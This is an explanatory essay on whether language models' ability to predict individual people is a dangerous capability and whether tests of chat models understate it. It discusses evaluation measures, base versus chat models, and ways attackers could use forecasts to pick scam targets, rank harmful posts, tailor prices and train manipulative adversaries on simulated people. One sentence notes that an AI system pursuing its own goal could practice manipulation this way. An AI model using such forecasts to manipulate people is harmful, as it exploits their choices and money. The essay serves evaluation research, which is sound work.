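# Predicting individual human behavior as a dangerous AI capability, and whether tests of chat models understate it

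## What it means to predict a person, and which version of a model does it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict what is likely to come next in a piece of writing by training on huge amounts of text. Much of that text records what people wanted, chose and regretted, so the models learn patterns in human behavior along with grammar and facts. Researchers in psychology, economics, marketing and political science now use them to forecast how people will answer a survey or act in an experiment, and some companies sell simulated customers and voters. A simulation of one person, built from that person's earlier answers, is called a digital twin.

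Someone who could predict how a particular person will respond to an offer, a threat or a plea could misuse that ability by choosing whichever one works. This raises the question of whether people who test AI systems for dangerous abilities should test for this one too. But "predicting people" covers several quite different abilities, and "the model" can mean several different versions, only one of which most users and most testers ever use.

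### The average, the spread and the person

Predicting a person means getting that person's behavior right for a reason that has to do with them. Suppose ten colleagues have lunch together every week, and five always tip 10 percent while the other five always tip 20. A forecaster who predicts 15 percent for everyone gets the group's average right but the spread wrong, since nobody tips 15. Another forecaster, who predicts 10 percent for five colleagues picked at random and 20 percent for the rest, gets both the average and the spread right but still has only a 50 percent chance of being right about any particular colleague.

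The forecaster who wrote 15 for everyone misses by five percentage points on average, and so, in the long run, does the one with the hat, so the average miss does not distinguish them. If half the colleagues tipped 14 percent and half tipped 16, writing 15 for everyone would miss by only one point. That would look like an excellent forecast of ten individuals, but it would contain no information about how any of them differs from the others.

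Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, set out the same tasks for survey research. They split a person's answer into the item mean, which is the average human answer to that question, and the person's deviation from it. A simulation can match the item means, the spread of answers around each mean, or each person's own deviation. Shuffling the predictions for a question among the participants preserves the average and the spread but destroys the match to individuals, which is the part that counts as individual prediction. Individual prediction includes quirks as well as general tendencies. For example, a person may like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less, and a description of their overall character may reveal neither.

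Researchers often don't make this distinction. Of 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 checked only averages, 11 also checked the spread, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. All six used some average of error or agreement, on which the 15-for-everybody strategy can also do well, and none reported how that strategy would have scored. *Beyond Averages* (2026) includes a dummy forecaster of this kind in a survey about 12 promotional offers. The dummy puts all its probability on the human mean for each offer, so it has zero error on the averages and a perfect correlation across offers, but no spread.

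Real models also differ in these ways. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on economic games, personality questionnaires and related tasks. General-purpose models came closer to the population's average but understated how much people differ. Models specially trained on behavioral data kept more of that variety but often did worse at predicting individuals. The individual-level scores are average errors and hit rates, so a good score may partly reflect knowledge of what most people do. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same problem in personality questionnaires, where many models had low average error even though their predictions stayed close to what they would guess about anybody.

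People also differ from one another and change with experience, which makes them hard to predict. Tom Stafford, in *Predicting human behaviour* (2026), distinguishes recalling a response from the training data, or interpolating between two such responses, from forecasting what someone will do in a new situation. Forecasts are most useful in new situations. Stafford doubts that language models can make them there, but this can be tested.

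### How a model turns a history into a forecast

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To forecast a choice, a researcher writes up the situation so that the next token is the choice.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used language models to predict people's decisions in strategic games. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value every round. The researchers gave the model the rules, the participant's role and all the players' offers and messages so far, and ended the text where the participant's decision came next. Suppose the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.63 and "reject" 0.27, with the remaining 0.10 on other words. Dividing the first two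 by 0.90, their total, gives a forecast of 70 percent accept and 30 percent reject. The model writes no text, and a second run would give the same numbers. The researchers excluded comparisons in which a model gave the decision words less than 80 percent of its probability on average, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities means little.

Digital-twin studies commonly place a description of the person before the question instead (a persona prompt) and record the model's written answer. This works with any chatbot, but one written answer doesn't show how close the model was to giving a different one.

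Predicting a person's choice is different from making a good choice. Shapira and colleagues note that a model that played these games exactly as game theory recommends would predict people badly, because people systematically depart from the recommended play. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an experiment in which a participant sees strings such as "bunkpunk" and "bloodshed" and presses E if the string is an English word or R if it isn't. The participant mistakenly presses R for "seaplane", and a good forecaster would have given that mistake a fair probability.

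To score such forecasts, Binz and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood. Take the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made, take its natural logarithm, and flip the sign. A model that was certain of the right choice scores 0, a coin flip between two options scores 0.69, and a model that gave the actual choice only a 10 percent chance scores 2.30. Lower is better. Here are two imaginary models on three of the participant's key presses:

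| Word | Key pressed | Model A's probability for that key | Score | Model B's probability for that key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bunkpunk | R | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| seaplane | R | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| bloodshed | E | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Average | | | 0.84 | | 0.55 |

Both models favored the right key twice out of three times, so a simple count of hits would call them equal. Model B wins because it left more room for the slip at "seaplane". Model A, for all its confidence, did worse than a coin. (When a choice takes up several tokens, Binz and colleagues add up the logarithms within that choice before averaging over choices.)

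A low score alone does not show whether a model is drawing on what people generally do or on what this participant has done. A model can lower its score just by learning that nearly everybody presses E at "bloodshed". It can also do so by using this participant's earlier key presses, which are in the same transcript and might show a habit of rejecting compound words.

### Base models, chat models and fine-tuned versions

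The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages. In pretraining, developers train a neural network on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since many web pages are lists of questions.

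Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, called a chat model. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and reward it for responses that human raters prefer and for correct solutions to math and coding problems. The company usually builds filters, web search and an interface around it. When people talk about "testing an AI", they nearly always mean testing a chat model.

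A fine-tuned version is a base or chat model trained further on a specialized dataset, here records of human choices. Centaur, for example, is a language model trained further on transcripts of psychology experiments. Some researchers also call this post-training, which is technically reasonable. But the terms are worth keeping separate, because training a model to be a helpful assistant and training it to imitate people's choices may shift its forecasts in opposite directions.

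The versions differ in who can use them. Anyone with an internet connection can use a chat model. If a model is closed, meaning the company keeps its parameters private, usually only the company's staff can use the base model, though customers can sometimes have a model fine-tuned on their own data. Ahn and colleagues, for example, evaluate a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on survey participants' earlier answers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model and retrain it. The developer cannot recall it, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and nobody monitors what happens on a private machine. Many open-weight families, such as Qwen, Llama and Olmo, include base models, but not at every size. Binz and colleagues could not get base models for the larger sizes of the latest Qwen generations.

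The choice of version matters when forecasting people. Binz and colleagues found that base models did this better than the chat models made from them in almost every direct comparison.

The original papers use the word "alignment" in different ways. Binz and colleagues use "behavioral alignment" for how closely a model's outputs resemble human behavior. Shapira and colleagues call a model "aligned" if it has gone through post-training. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, alignment is a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. One research finding could therefore be summarized as "aligned models are less aligned", meaning that post-trained models behave less like humans. That finding has no bearing on whether the models are safe. Below, "alignment" has only the safety meaning, and the other two are called "similarity to human behavior"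 and "post-training".

### Testing for a dangerous capability

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts a skill as a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The danger therefore depends on who uses the model and what they already have. A model that writes propaganda adds little for someone without an audience. By the same reasoning, a forecast of how Maria will respond to an offer adds little for someone who cannot reach her, or whose existing tools forecast her just as well. The guide also distinguishes testing for dangerous capabilities from testing for alignment, since a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous in the hands of a malicious user.

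A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how close a model is to a level of ability at which severe harm becomes feasible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for handling very capable AI, lists the usual forms: multiple-choice questions, practical tasks that the model attempts with software tools, free-form answers graded by humans, and trials that measure how far people get with the model's help. Nearly all of these are proxies for the real danger. Testers can't let an amateur try to build a biological weapon, so they check whether the model helps with a written test about one step of the process. A test of individual prediction would also be a proxy, since forecasting a choice in an experiment differs from exploiting a person.

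A model's first answer to a tester can fall well short of what the model can do. Elicitation is the effort to close that gap with better prompts, software tools, more computation per answer or further training. Google DeepMind describes the aim as a score that reflects what a motivated bad actor could get out of the model with comparable effort. One team raised scores on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times, partly by letting the model use tools and reason in steps. Likewise, a chat model's reply that "I can't know what she will choose" is very little evidence of how well it can predict her choice. Testers can always try something more, and Google DeepMind leaves open how much effort is enough.

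The chat model is usually the strongest version of a model, because much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from post-training. It therefore makes sense to test the chat model first for most abilities that worry testers, but predicting people might be an exception.

### Two questions with separate answers

Predicting a particular person's choices is dangerous if it gives an attacker a real advantage in harming that person, beyond the tools the attacker already has. Whether companies and legislators list it as a dangerous capability is a separate question.

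Tests of chat models understate how well AI can predict individuals if base models or fine-tuned versions predict them better than the chat models evaluators normally test, and if ordinary elicitation would not make up the difference.

Whether predicting individuals is dangerous and whether tests of chat models understate the ability are separate questions, and either answer can be yes without the other. Base models might forecast key presses in word experiments far better than any chatbot does, without this being any use to a con artist. Or a chat model with access to a victim's old messages might already predict the victim's replies as well as any other version could, in which case the danger would be real and an ordinary test would find it. The two questions also need different evidence. Comparing the negative log-likelihoods of two versions of a model helps answer the understatement question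 but not the danger question. It may not settle even the understatement question, because a base model could score better by capturing the average and spread of responses more accurately, without predicting Maria any better.

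## Stating how prediction could be used to harm someone

A forecast of what Maria will do can harm her only if somebody acts on it. Someone who wants her money, vote or password could use forecasts to decide whether to approach her, what to say or offer, and when. They could also practice on a simulation of her before approaching her. These uses need different kinds of forecast, and some don't require knowing anything about Maria in particular.

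### Predicting a choice and predicting how it changes

Suppose a charity can afford to send letters to only one of two groups of 100 people. In the first group, 80 people would donate without a letter and 82 with one. In the second, 10 would donate without a letter and 25 with one. The letters would therefore bring in 2 extra donations from the first group and 15 from the second. Somebody who forecasts donations perfectly but ignores the letters' effect would still recommend the first group, because most people in it donate.

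The treatment effect of an intervention, such as a letter, is how much it changes what someone does. The term comes from medical trials. Predicting a response means forecasting this effect, while predicting a choice means forecasting what someone will do in a given situation.

In principle, a forecaster could estimate the letter's effect by predicting people's choices with and without it and subtracting. But errors that are small compared with the total number of donations can be larger than the effect itself. If the two forecasts for the first group each miss by 5 donations, in opposite directions, a true gain of 2 donations will look like a gain of 12 or a loss of 8. Predictions of responses are also harder to check than predictions of choices. Anyone who predicted that Maria would donate can wait and see whether she does, but nobody can observe both what she did after getting the letter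 and what she would have done without it. Researchers can send the letter to a random half of a group and compare the halves, but this gives the average effect, not Maria's own.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether models that predict people's answers well also predict how people respond to an intervention. They used data from an experiment that tested 11 interventions meant to change climate attitudes and behavior on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) received each participant's profile and predicted that person's belief in climate change, support for climate policy and pro-environmental action on scales from 0 to 100.

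The language models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average. Two ordinary regression models fitted to human data did only slightly better, at 23.0 and 23.7 points. But the regressions had about half the language models' error in predicting the average effects of the interventions, at 4.3 to 4.4 points compared with 8.7 to 9.4. Across countries, the two kinds of error had a correlation of only 0.10, so how well the models predicted people's answers in a country was a poor guide to how well they would predict the effects there.

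Improving forecasts of individual answers could make forecasts of treatment effects worse. When Li and Ji added answers from similar respondents to the prompt, all three models reached their lowest error on individual answers, but their error on treatment effects rose in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For climate action, Claude 3 Haiku's error on treatment effects rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that told the models to reason through a psychological theory of values, beliefs and norms lowered the error on treatment effects in 8 of 9 combinations, but someone choosing prompts by their accuracy on individual answers would not reliably have picked it.

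Li and Ji suspect that the models partly infer people's actions from their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers. The best models available in late 2026 are much stronger than the three tested and may be better at both tasks. Li and Ji also measured average effects, so their results don't show how well the models would predict one person's response. Still, a good score at forecasting choices isn't evidence that a model can forecast responses.

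For some attacks, predicting how a person will respond is nearly the same as predicting how much the attack will change their behavior. Almost nobody sends their savings to a stranger without being asked, so the chance that a target agrees to a scam is nearly equal to the scam's effect on that chance. A fraudster therefore only needs to predict the target's response, though the target's records may contain no similar situation. A political campaign that wants to change votes also needs to predict how people would vote without its influence, because most of them would vote for somebody anyway.

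### Choosing whom to approach

Forecasts help an attacker choose targets when each attempt takes a lot of time or is risky. A fraud ring whose members spend hours on the phone with each target wastes that time if the attempt fails. An intelligence service looking for an official who would sell secrets could be exposed if it approaches the wrong one.

Such an attacker can benefit from forecasts that are wrong about most people. If 100 people out of 10,000 would fall for a scam and the fraud ring has time to call 500, calling at random reaches 5 of the 100 on average. If a model's ranking puts 40 of them among the top 500, the ring finds eight times as many victims, even though the other 460 people it calls turn it down. A test that measured only how often the model was right about a given person could easily make this ability look worthless.

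For this to work, the attacker needs records that distinguish likely victims from everybody else, and the model has to use them to pick victims better than the attacker's existing method, such as a list of people who have fallen for scams before. Each attempt must also cost money, take effort or carry some risk. Otherwise, the ring can approach all 10,000 people and see who responds. Cheap AI-written messages could therefore make prediction less valuable here, though banks and police notice mass attempts more easily.

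A ranking might also help an attacker spread false claims. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) compares human participants with language models on whether they would believe and share the same false claims. The simulated responses gave too much weight to people's attitudes and too little to their social networks. An attacker relying on these simulations would tend to pick people whose opinions fit the claim and might overlook people who share things because of who they know.

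The people most likely to agree with a message after reading it are often those who agreed already. Someone who wants to change opinions therefore has to predict how people would respond to the message, to find those whose opinions it would change.

### Choosing what to say or offer

An attacker who sends everyone the same message only needs to know which message works best on average. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer tested how well a language model can predict this in a *Nature* study from July 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The researchers who ran those experiments had all registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

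Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, a description of a hypothetical American, one message from an experiment, and the survey question that followed. GPT-4 then estimated how that person would answer. The researchers repeated this for many hypothetical people and compared the average answers after different messages to predict each message's effect.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predicted effects and the actual ones in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study with a slightly different collection of 476 effects and 105,165 participants. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted and actual effects lay exactly on a line. GPT-4 equaled or beat the human forecasters. It could have remembered some of the published results from its training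 data, but the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in that data.

The *Nature* version also found high correlations for well-known open-weight models. In a second collection of 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that each test many interventions, the correlations across 606 effects were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

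GPT-4 was much worse at judging how large the effects were. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary on the study that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. This matters to a health agency deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost, but less to someone choosing between messages. If three messages really change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the message with the highest prediction is still the most effective.

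The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could predict which social media posts would lower people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. According to Bickley, the model could help someone pick the most effective harmful posts from an existing set, even though it may refuse to write such posts.

Post-training can teach a chat model to refuse requests for recognizably harmful text, but this doesn't remove its ability to predict a post's effect, because writing and predicting are separate tasks. A request to predict how a 50-year-old nurse would answer a survey question after reading a post doesn't look harmful. A health agency deciding which false claims to rebut first would ask the same thing, and the person asking doesn't have to say how they will use the answer. An attacker also doesn't need the model to write anything, since plenty of misleading posts are already in circulation.

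A developer could train the model to refuse these requests too, and Bickley suggests that safeguards may need to cover the ranking and targeting of harmful persuasion. The model would then also refuse the health agency, unless the developer could distinguish the agency's requests from an attacker's. Training the model to refuse might not remove the underlying knowledge, and an attacker with an open-weight model could train the refusals away or use a base model that never learned to refuse.

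Tools other than chatbots could also be used for harm. *Supervised Learning Objectives for High-Dimensional Treatment Effects* (2026) develops statistical methods for estimating how a text affects its readers, and warns that people could use them to select fake product reviews, mislead investors or exploit the vulnerabilities of particular audiences. The paper recommends that users check the estimates against randomized data and disclose when they have optimized a text in this way, but a fraudster has no reason to disclose it.

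None of this requires predicting how Maria differs from other people. An evaluator who tested only individual prediction would miss the ability to choose the best message for a whole population, which the *Nature* study demonstrated.

How much an attacker gains by choosing a separate message for each person depends on how differently people respond. Suppose an attacker has two messages, A and B, and 1,000 people to send them to. Half of the people respond to A 10 percent of the time and to B 2 percent of the time, and the other half do the reverse. The attacker would get 60 responses on average by choosing messages at random or by sending everyone A. An attacker who correctly guesses the better message for 60 percent of people would get an average of 68 responses, 60 from the 600 people sent the right message and 8 from the 400 sent the wrong one.

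Now suppose the rates are 6.5 and 5.5 percent instead. Random choice still wins 60 responses, but there is much less to gain from sorting people:

| People sorted correctly | Responses if the rates are 10% and 2% | Responses if the rates are 6.5% and 5.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random choice) | 60 | 60 |
| 60% | 68 | 61 |
| 90% | 92 | 64 |
| 100% | 100 | 65 |

The gain over random choice is the number of people, times the amount by which accuracy exceeds 50 percent, times the gap between the two response rates. With 60 percent accuracy and the wider gap, the gain is 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.08, or 8 extra responses. A perfect forecaster with the narrow gap gets fewer extra responses than a poor forecaster with the wide one. An evaluator who measured only forecast accuracy could not tell which gap an attacker would have.

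Everyone in this example has the same average response rate, 6 percent, so knowing who is generally gullible wouldn't help the attacker, who has to know which message suits which person. If everyone instead responded to A at 10 percent and to B at 2 percent, the attacker could send A to all 1,000 people and get 100 responses without knowing anything about them.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of difference is harder for models to predict. In a study summarized in *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 154 psychology experiments. The simulations reproduced 76 percent of the main effects (the overall effects of what the experimenters changed), but only 47 percent of the interactions, in which the size of one effect depends on something else. Matching messages to people relies on an interaction between the message and the person. The 47 percent is only a rough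 guide, because many interactions in psychology are between two parts of an experiment and don't involve differences between participants. Trials that compare personalized messages with generic ones are a more direct test.

Offers can be easier to tailor than arguments. If Maria would pay up to $80 for something and Tom up to $50, a seller who has to charge one price makes the most by charging $50, and takes in $100. A seller who knows both limits can charge each of them the maximum and take in $130, with the extra $30 coming from Maria. To do this, the seller has to forecast what each person would choose at various prices, a task close to the bargaining games that Shapira and colleagues used. The seller also has to be able to charge customers different prices without their finding out or reselling to each other. A negotiator who can foresee the worst deal the other side would accept has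 the same advantage.

### Choosing when to act

Someone in long-term contact with Maria, such as an abusive partner or a company whose gambling app is on her phone, can wait for a moment when she is more likely to give in. The attacker would need up-to-date information about her, and her response would have to vary enough from hour to hour or week to week to make waiting worthwhile. In research on people who make decisions with AI assistance, *Position* (2025) presents a timing-based attack that exploits the way people act in sequence.

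Timing can also work without any information about the individual. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, asked online participants to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and to do nothing when they saw a rare one. The rare symbol made up 10 percent of the 350 shown. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict when people would press the key, using data from 770 people who had seen the symbols in random order. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to rearrange the symbols so that this network, acting as a simulated participant, would make as many mistakes as possible. The adversary could not change the number of each kind of symbol.

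In a test on 139 new people, the adversary's arrangement led to 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for the random order. The adversary had moved many of the rare symbols toward the end of the session, when people make more errors. It could not put all of them there, because people would probably have become more alert if the rare symbols had come close together. The effect is modest, and the analysis left out everyone who made 32 errors or more. But the adversary received no information about how any particular participant was doing, so it caused the extra errors using only patterns in how people behave on average.

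### Practicing against a simulated person

Testing manipulative tactics on real people is slow, and a failed attempt may put the target on guard. An attacker can instead practice on a simulated person, starting over thousands of times without the simulation becoming suspicious between attempts. Anyone with enough data and computing power to build the simulation could use this method, including an AI system pursuing its own goal. In two further experiments, Dezfouli and colleagues trained adversaries on simulated people and then let them react to real people's choices.

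In the first, participants repeatedly chose between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. They saw a smiley face, worth one cent, if the square they picked held a reward. The adversary's goal was to make them prefer one of the squares, the target. Before each choice, it set whether each square would hold a reward, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each over the whole session, so it couldn't just put more rewards on the target.

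The researchers trained a neural network to predict the choices of 484 people who had played without this adversary. Training minimized the negative log-likelihood of those choices, the same measure that Binz and colleagues use to score language models. The adversary then practiced against the network, which acted as a simulated player. When the adversary faced real people, the network tracked each person's choices and rewards and gave it a running summary of them.

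The 157 people who played against the adversary chose the target square 70 percent of the time. The adversary usually rewarded the target often at first. Once a player had settled on it, the adversary placed the other square's rewards at moments when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player never saw them. One simulated player tended to try the other square, find nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other square right after each failed try.

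In the second experiment, which was about trust, a participant received 20 units of money in each of 10 rounds and decided how much to send to a partner. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the partner decided how much to return. The adversary played the partner. The researchers had first trained a network on data from 232 people, then trained the adversary against that network. One version, designed to earn as much as possible, repaid generously in the early rounds, cut repayments sharply once the participant trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random.

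The researchers also used the same method for a cooperative goal, training another version to make both players' total earnings as equal as possible. With 155 people, it left a smaller gap in earnings than either the random partner or the greedy version did. For example, if a participant sent 10 units, the partner received 30 and returned about a third of it, leaving both with 20.

An adversary's success depended on which opponent it had practiced against. The researchers trained another adversary for the two-squares game against a simple learning algorithm, which it steered to the target 73.4 percent of the time. Against the simulated human player, that adversary succeeded only 58.1 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for the one that had practiced on the simulated human. An even split would give 50 percent, so the adversary that practiced on the wrong opponent lost more than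 two-thirds of the advantage. This suggests that a more accurate simulation gives more influence, though an algorithm differs from a person much more than Maria differs from Tom.

The study does not show how much the adversary gained from following each individual. Every player in the two-squares game faced an adversary that reacted to their choices, and the researchers did not test one that ignored those choices for comparison. The network also used the same parameters for everyone, and its only information about a player was what that player had done in the session. Some of the 20-point gain over an even split may therefore have come from tactics that work on nearly anyone.

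The adversary also controlled when each square gave a reward. Most attackers lack that kind of control, though the operator of a game or an app might have it; a stranger on the phone doesn't. The stakes were small too. Participants received 40 cents plus a cent for each smiley face or unit of money, so they had little reason to look for a trick. People guarding their savings might be more careful.

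An attacker who practices on a simulation also faces the problem that it may predict badly in the unusual situations the attack creates. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their networks on people whom nobody was trying to steer, but the adversary's job was to create such situations. The researchers kept the networks very small to limit this risk. In the two-squares game, the adversary did somewhat worse against real people (70 percent) than in simulation (76.4 percent). The researchers think this may be because the two groups of participants came from different populations.

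The problem is likely to be worse for a language model that imitates Maria in conversation. An attacker who searches for whatever works on the simulation may end up exploiting flaws that Maria doesn't share. If the simulation is more agreeable than Maria, a plea that always works on it may make her hang up. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reports on a study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modeled on. Expressing someone's views is easier than reacting to pressure as that person would. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) find little guidance, even for ordinary research, on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about human behavior.

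Practicing therefore demands more of a model than the other uses do. The model has to predict how Maria would respond to each move in a sequence, including moves nobody has tried on her. An attacker could correct some of the model's errors along the way. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that scientists who use their method to design experiments retrain the simulation on the results of each attempt and try again. A fraud ring that calls hundreds of people a week could do the same, but someone with only one chance to deceive Maria could not.

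## Measuring whether a model predicts the person or only the average

Suppose four people rate something on a scale from 0 to 100 and answer 55, 60, 65 and 60. A forecaster who guesses 60 for all of them misses by 2.5 points on average. Digital-twin studies often define accuracy as 1 minus the average miss divided by the range of the scale, so this forecaster is 97.5 percent accurate without knowing anything about the four individuals.

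Another forecaster guesses 45, 50, 55 and 50. Every guess is 10 points too low, so the accuracy is 90 percent. But the guesses put the four people in the right order and the right distance apart, which is what a fraud ring would want to know when deciding whom to call. An evaluator who went by accuracy would be more concerned about the other forecaster, even though this one is more useful to the fraud ring.

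To test whether a model predicts individuals, an evaluator needs a score that the model can't raise just by knowing the average. The evaluator also needs to know how high that score could go, since people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice.

### Splitting an answer into parts

Ahn and colleagues score only how well a model predicts each person's deviation from the item mean. They subtract the item mean from each human answer and each prediction, then square the correlation between the two sets of differences. The result is the share of the variation in people's deviations that a straight-line rule based on the model's predictions could explain. The forecaster who guesses 60 for everyone gets no credit because those guesses don't vary after the subtraction, while the one whose guesses are all 10 points too low gets 100 percent.

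Some of the deviation is unpredictable. Suppose people rate jazz at 50 on average, and Maria rates it at 75 in March and 71 in April, so her deviations are 25 and 21. The part common to both months, roughly 23 points, is stable signal, and the change between them is noise. If Maria rates most things about 4 points higher than other people do, those 4 points are the person signal. The remaining 19 or so are the person-by-item signal, her particular liking for jazz. Two answers from one person allow only a rough split, but with many people and many questions, researchers can estimate how large each part is overall.

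This measurement requires people who have answered the same questions twice. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 people in the United States in four rounds, which took each of them almost two and a half hours in total. The first three rounds contained 500 questions on demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, along with classic experiments on biases in judgment and 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price. The fourth round repeated the experiments and the purchase decisions, 88 questions in all.

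Ahn and colleagues used 49 of the repeated questions and found a correlation of 0.612 between people's deviations on the two occasions. If each deviation is a stable part plus noise, and the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other, then the two occasions share only the stable part. The correlation then equals the stable part's share of the variation:

correlation = variance of stable part ÷ (variance of stable part + variance of noise)

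The test-retest ceiling is therefore 61.2 percent. A forecaster who knew everyone's stable tendencies perfectly would reach that score, and the other 38.8 percent is noise.

The digital twins that Toubia and colleagues had built from these people's other answers, using GPT-4.1-mini, scored 5.28 percent, about 9 percent of the ceiling. Ahn and colleagues also calculated how much of each kind of signal the twins captured, and how much one could capture by assuming that people would simply repeat their earlier answer:

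| Part of the deviation | Share of the variation | Captured by the person's earlier answer | Captured by the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Noise | 38.8% | none | none |

The earlier answer is itself noisy, so it misses some of the stable signal. The twins were worst at capturing the largest part, the person-by-item signal. They did better where their records related directly to the question. The records included political party and ideology, which are relevant to policy questions. On ten questions about whether people supported a policy, the person-by-item signal that the twins captured made up 13.4 percent of the variation in deviations. On 29 other questions, it made up 0.4 percent, although the signal available was nearly as large.

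The twins may have done badly because the records lacked the relevant information or because the model failed to use it. To see how much information the records contained, Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a number from many variables, to the same records. It scored 15.35 percent, nearly three times the twins' score, so the records contained a good deal of relevant information that the language model didn't use.

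But the regression had an advantage because, for each question, it learned from other participants' answers to that same question. If those answers showed that people with high thrift scores are more likely to drive across town for a discount, it could apply that pattern to Maria. The language model was given Maria's thrift score but had to infer whether thrift matters for this question and by how much. Neither was given Maria's own earlier answer. A company with thousands of customers can learn from past responses, as the regression did, when it repeats an offer, but someone making a new kind of request to a single target has no such responses to learn from and must predict as the language model did.

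### How 85 percent and a correlation of 0.20 can both be right

The best-known digital-twin result sounds much more impressive. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The researchers put each person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behavior, the model chose the same option as the real person 68.85 percent of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81.25 percent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the headline figure of 85 percent.

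This ratio compares the simulation with people's own consistency, but it doesn't isolate what the interview contributed. Simulations that received only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71 percent, so the interviews added about 14 points. More than half of that gain remained when the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, which lowered the ratio to 79 percent.

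Park and colleagues revised the paper in November 2026 under the title *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. In the new version, simulations based on demographics matched 60.4 percent of answers, those based on interviews 69.4 percent, and those based on both interviews and surveys 72.8 percent. Participants matched 79.5 percent of their own answers. The richer information closed about 65 percent of the gap between the demographic simulations and people's consistency with themselves. It also improved predictions of personality traits, but not of choices in economic games played for real money.

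Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, put twins to a harder test. They invited the participants in Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. In all, 1,784 of them took part. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text, and asked it the new questions. They also ran it with only 14 demographic facts about the person and with no information about the person at all:

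| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding hundreds of answers about a person to the demographic facts raised accuracy by only 0.002, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even random answers were 63 percent accurate, because on most scales a random guess lands fairly close to the truth. The correlation rose more. Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each outcome, so it measures how well the twins rank people. The average of 0.197 is low, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence.

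For some outcomes the twins did much better. On a question about feeling a lack of control, the full records raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins became much better at telling who felt less in control than others, but their answers were still about as far from the real ones as before, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the improvement.

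Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues, but Peng and colleagues explain that these run across questions for each person, instead of across people for each question. The difference matters a great deal. Suppose Maria and Tom rate how much they enjoy three things, and a forecaster gives both of them the average:

| | Pizza | Waiting in line | Dental surgery |
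|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| Tom | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| Forecast for both | 85 | 45 | 15 |

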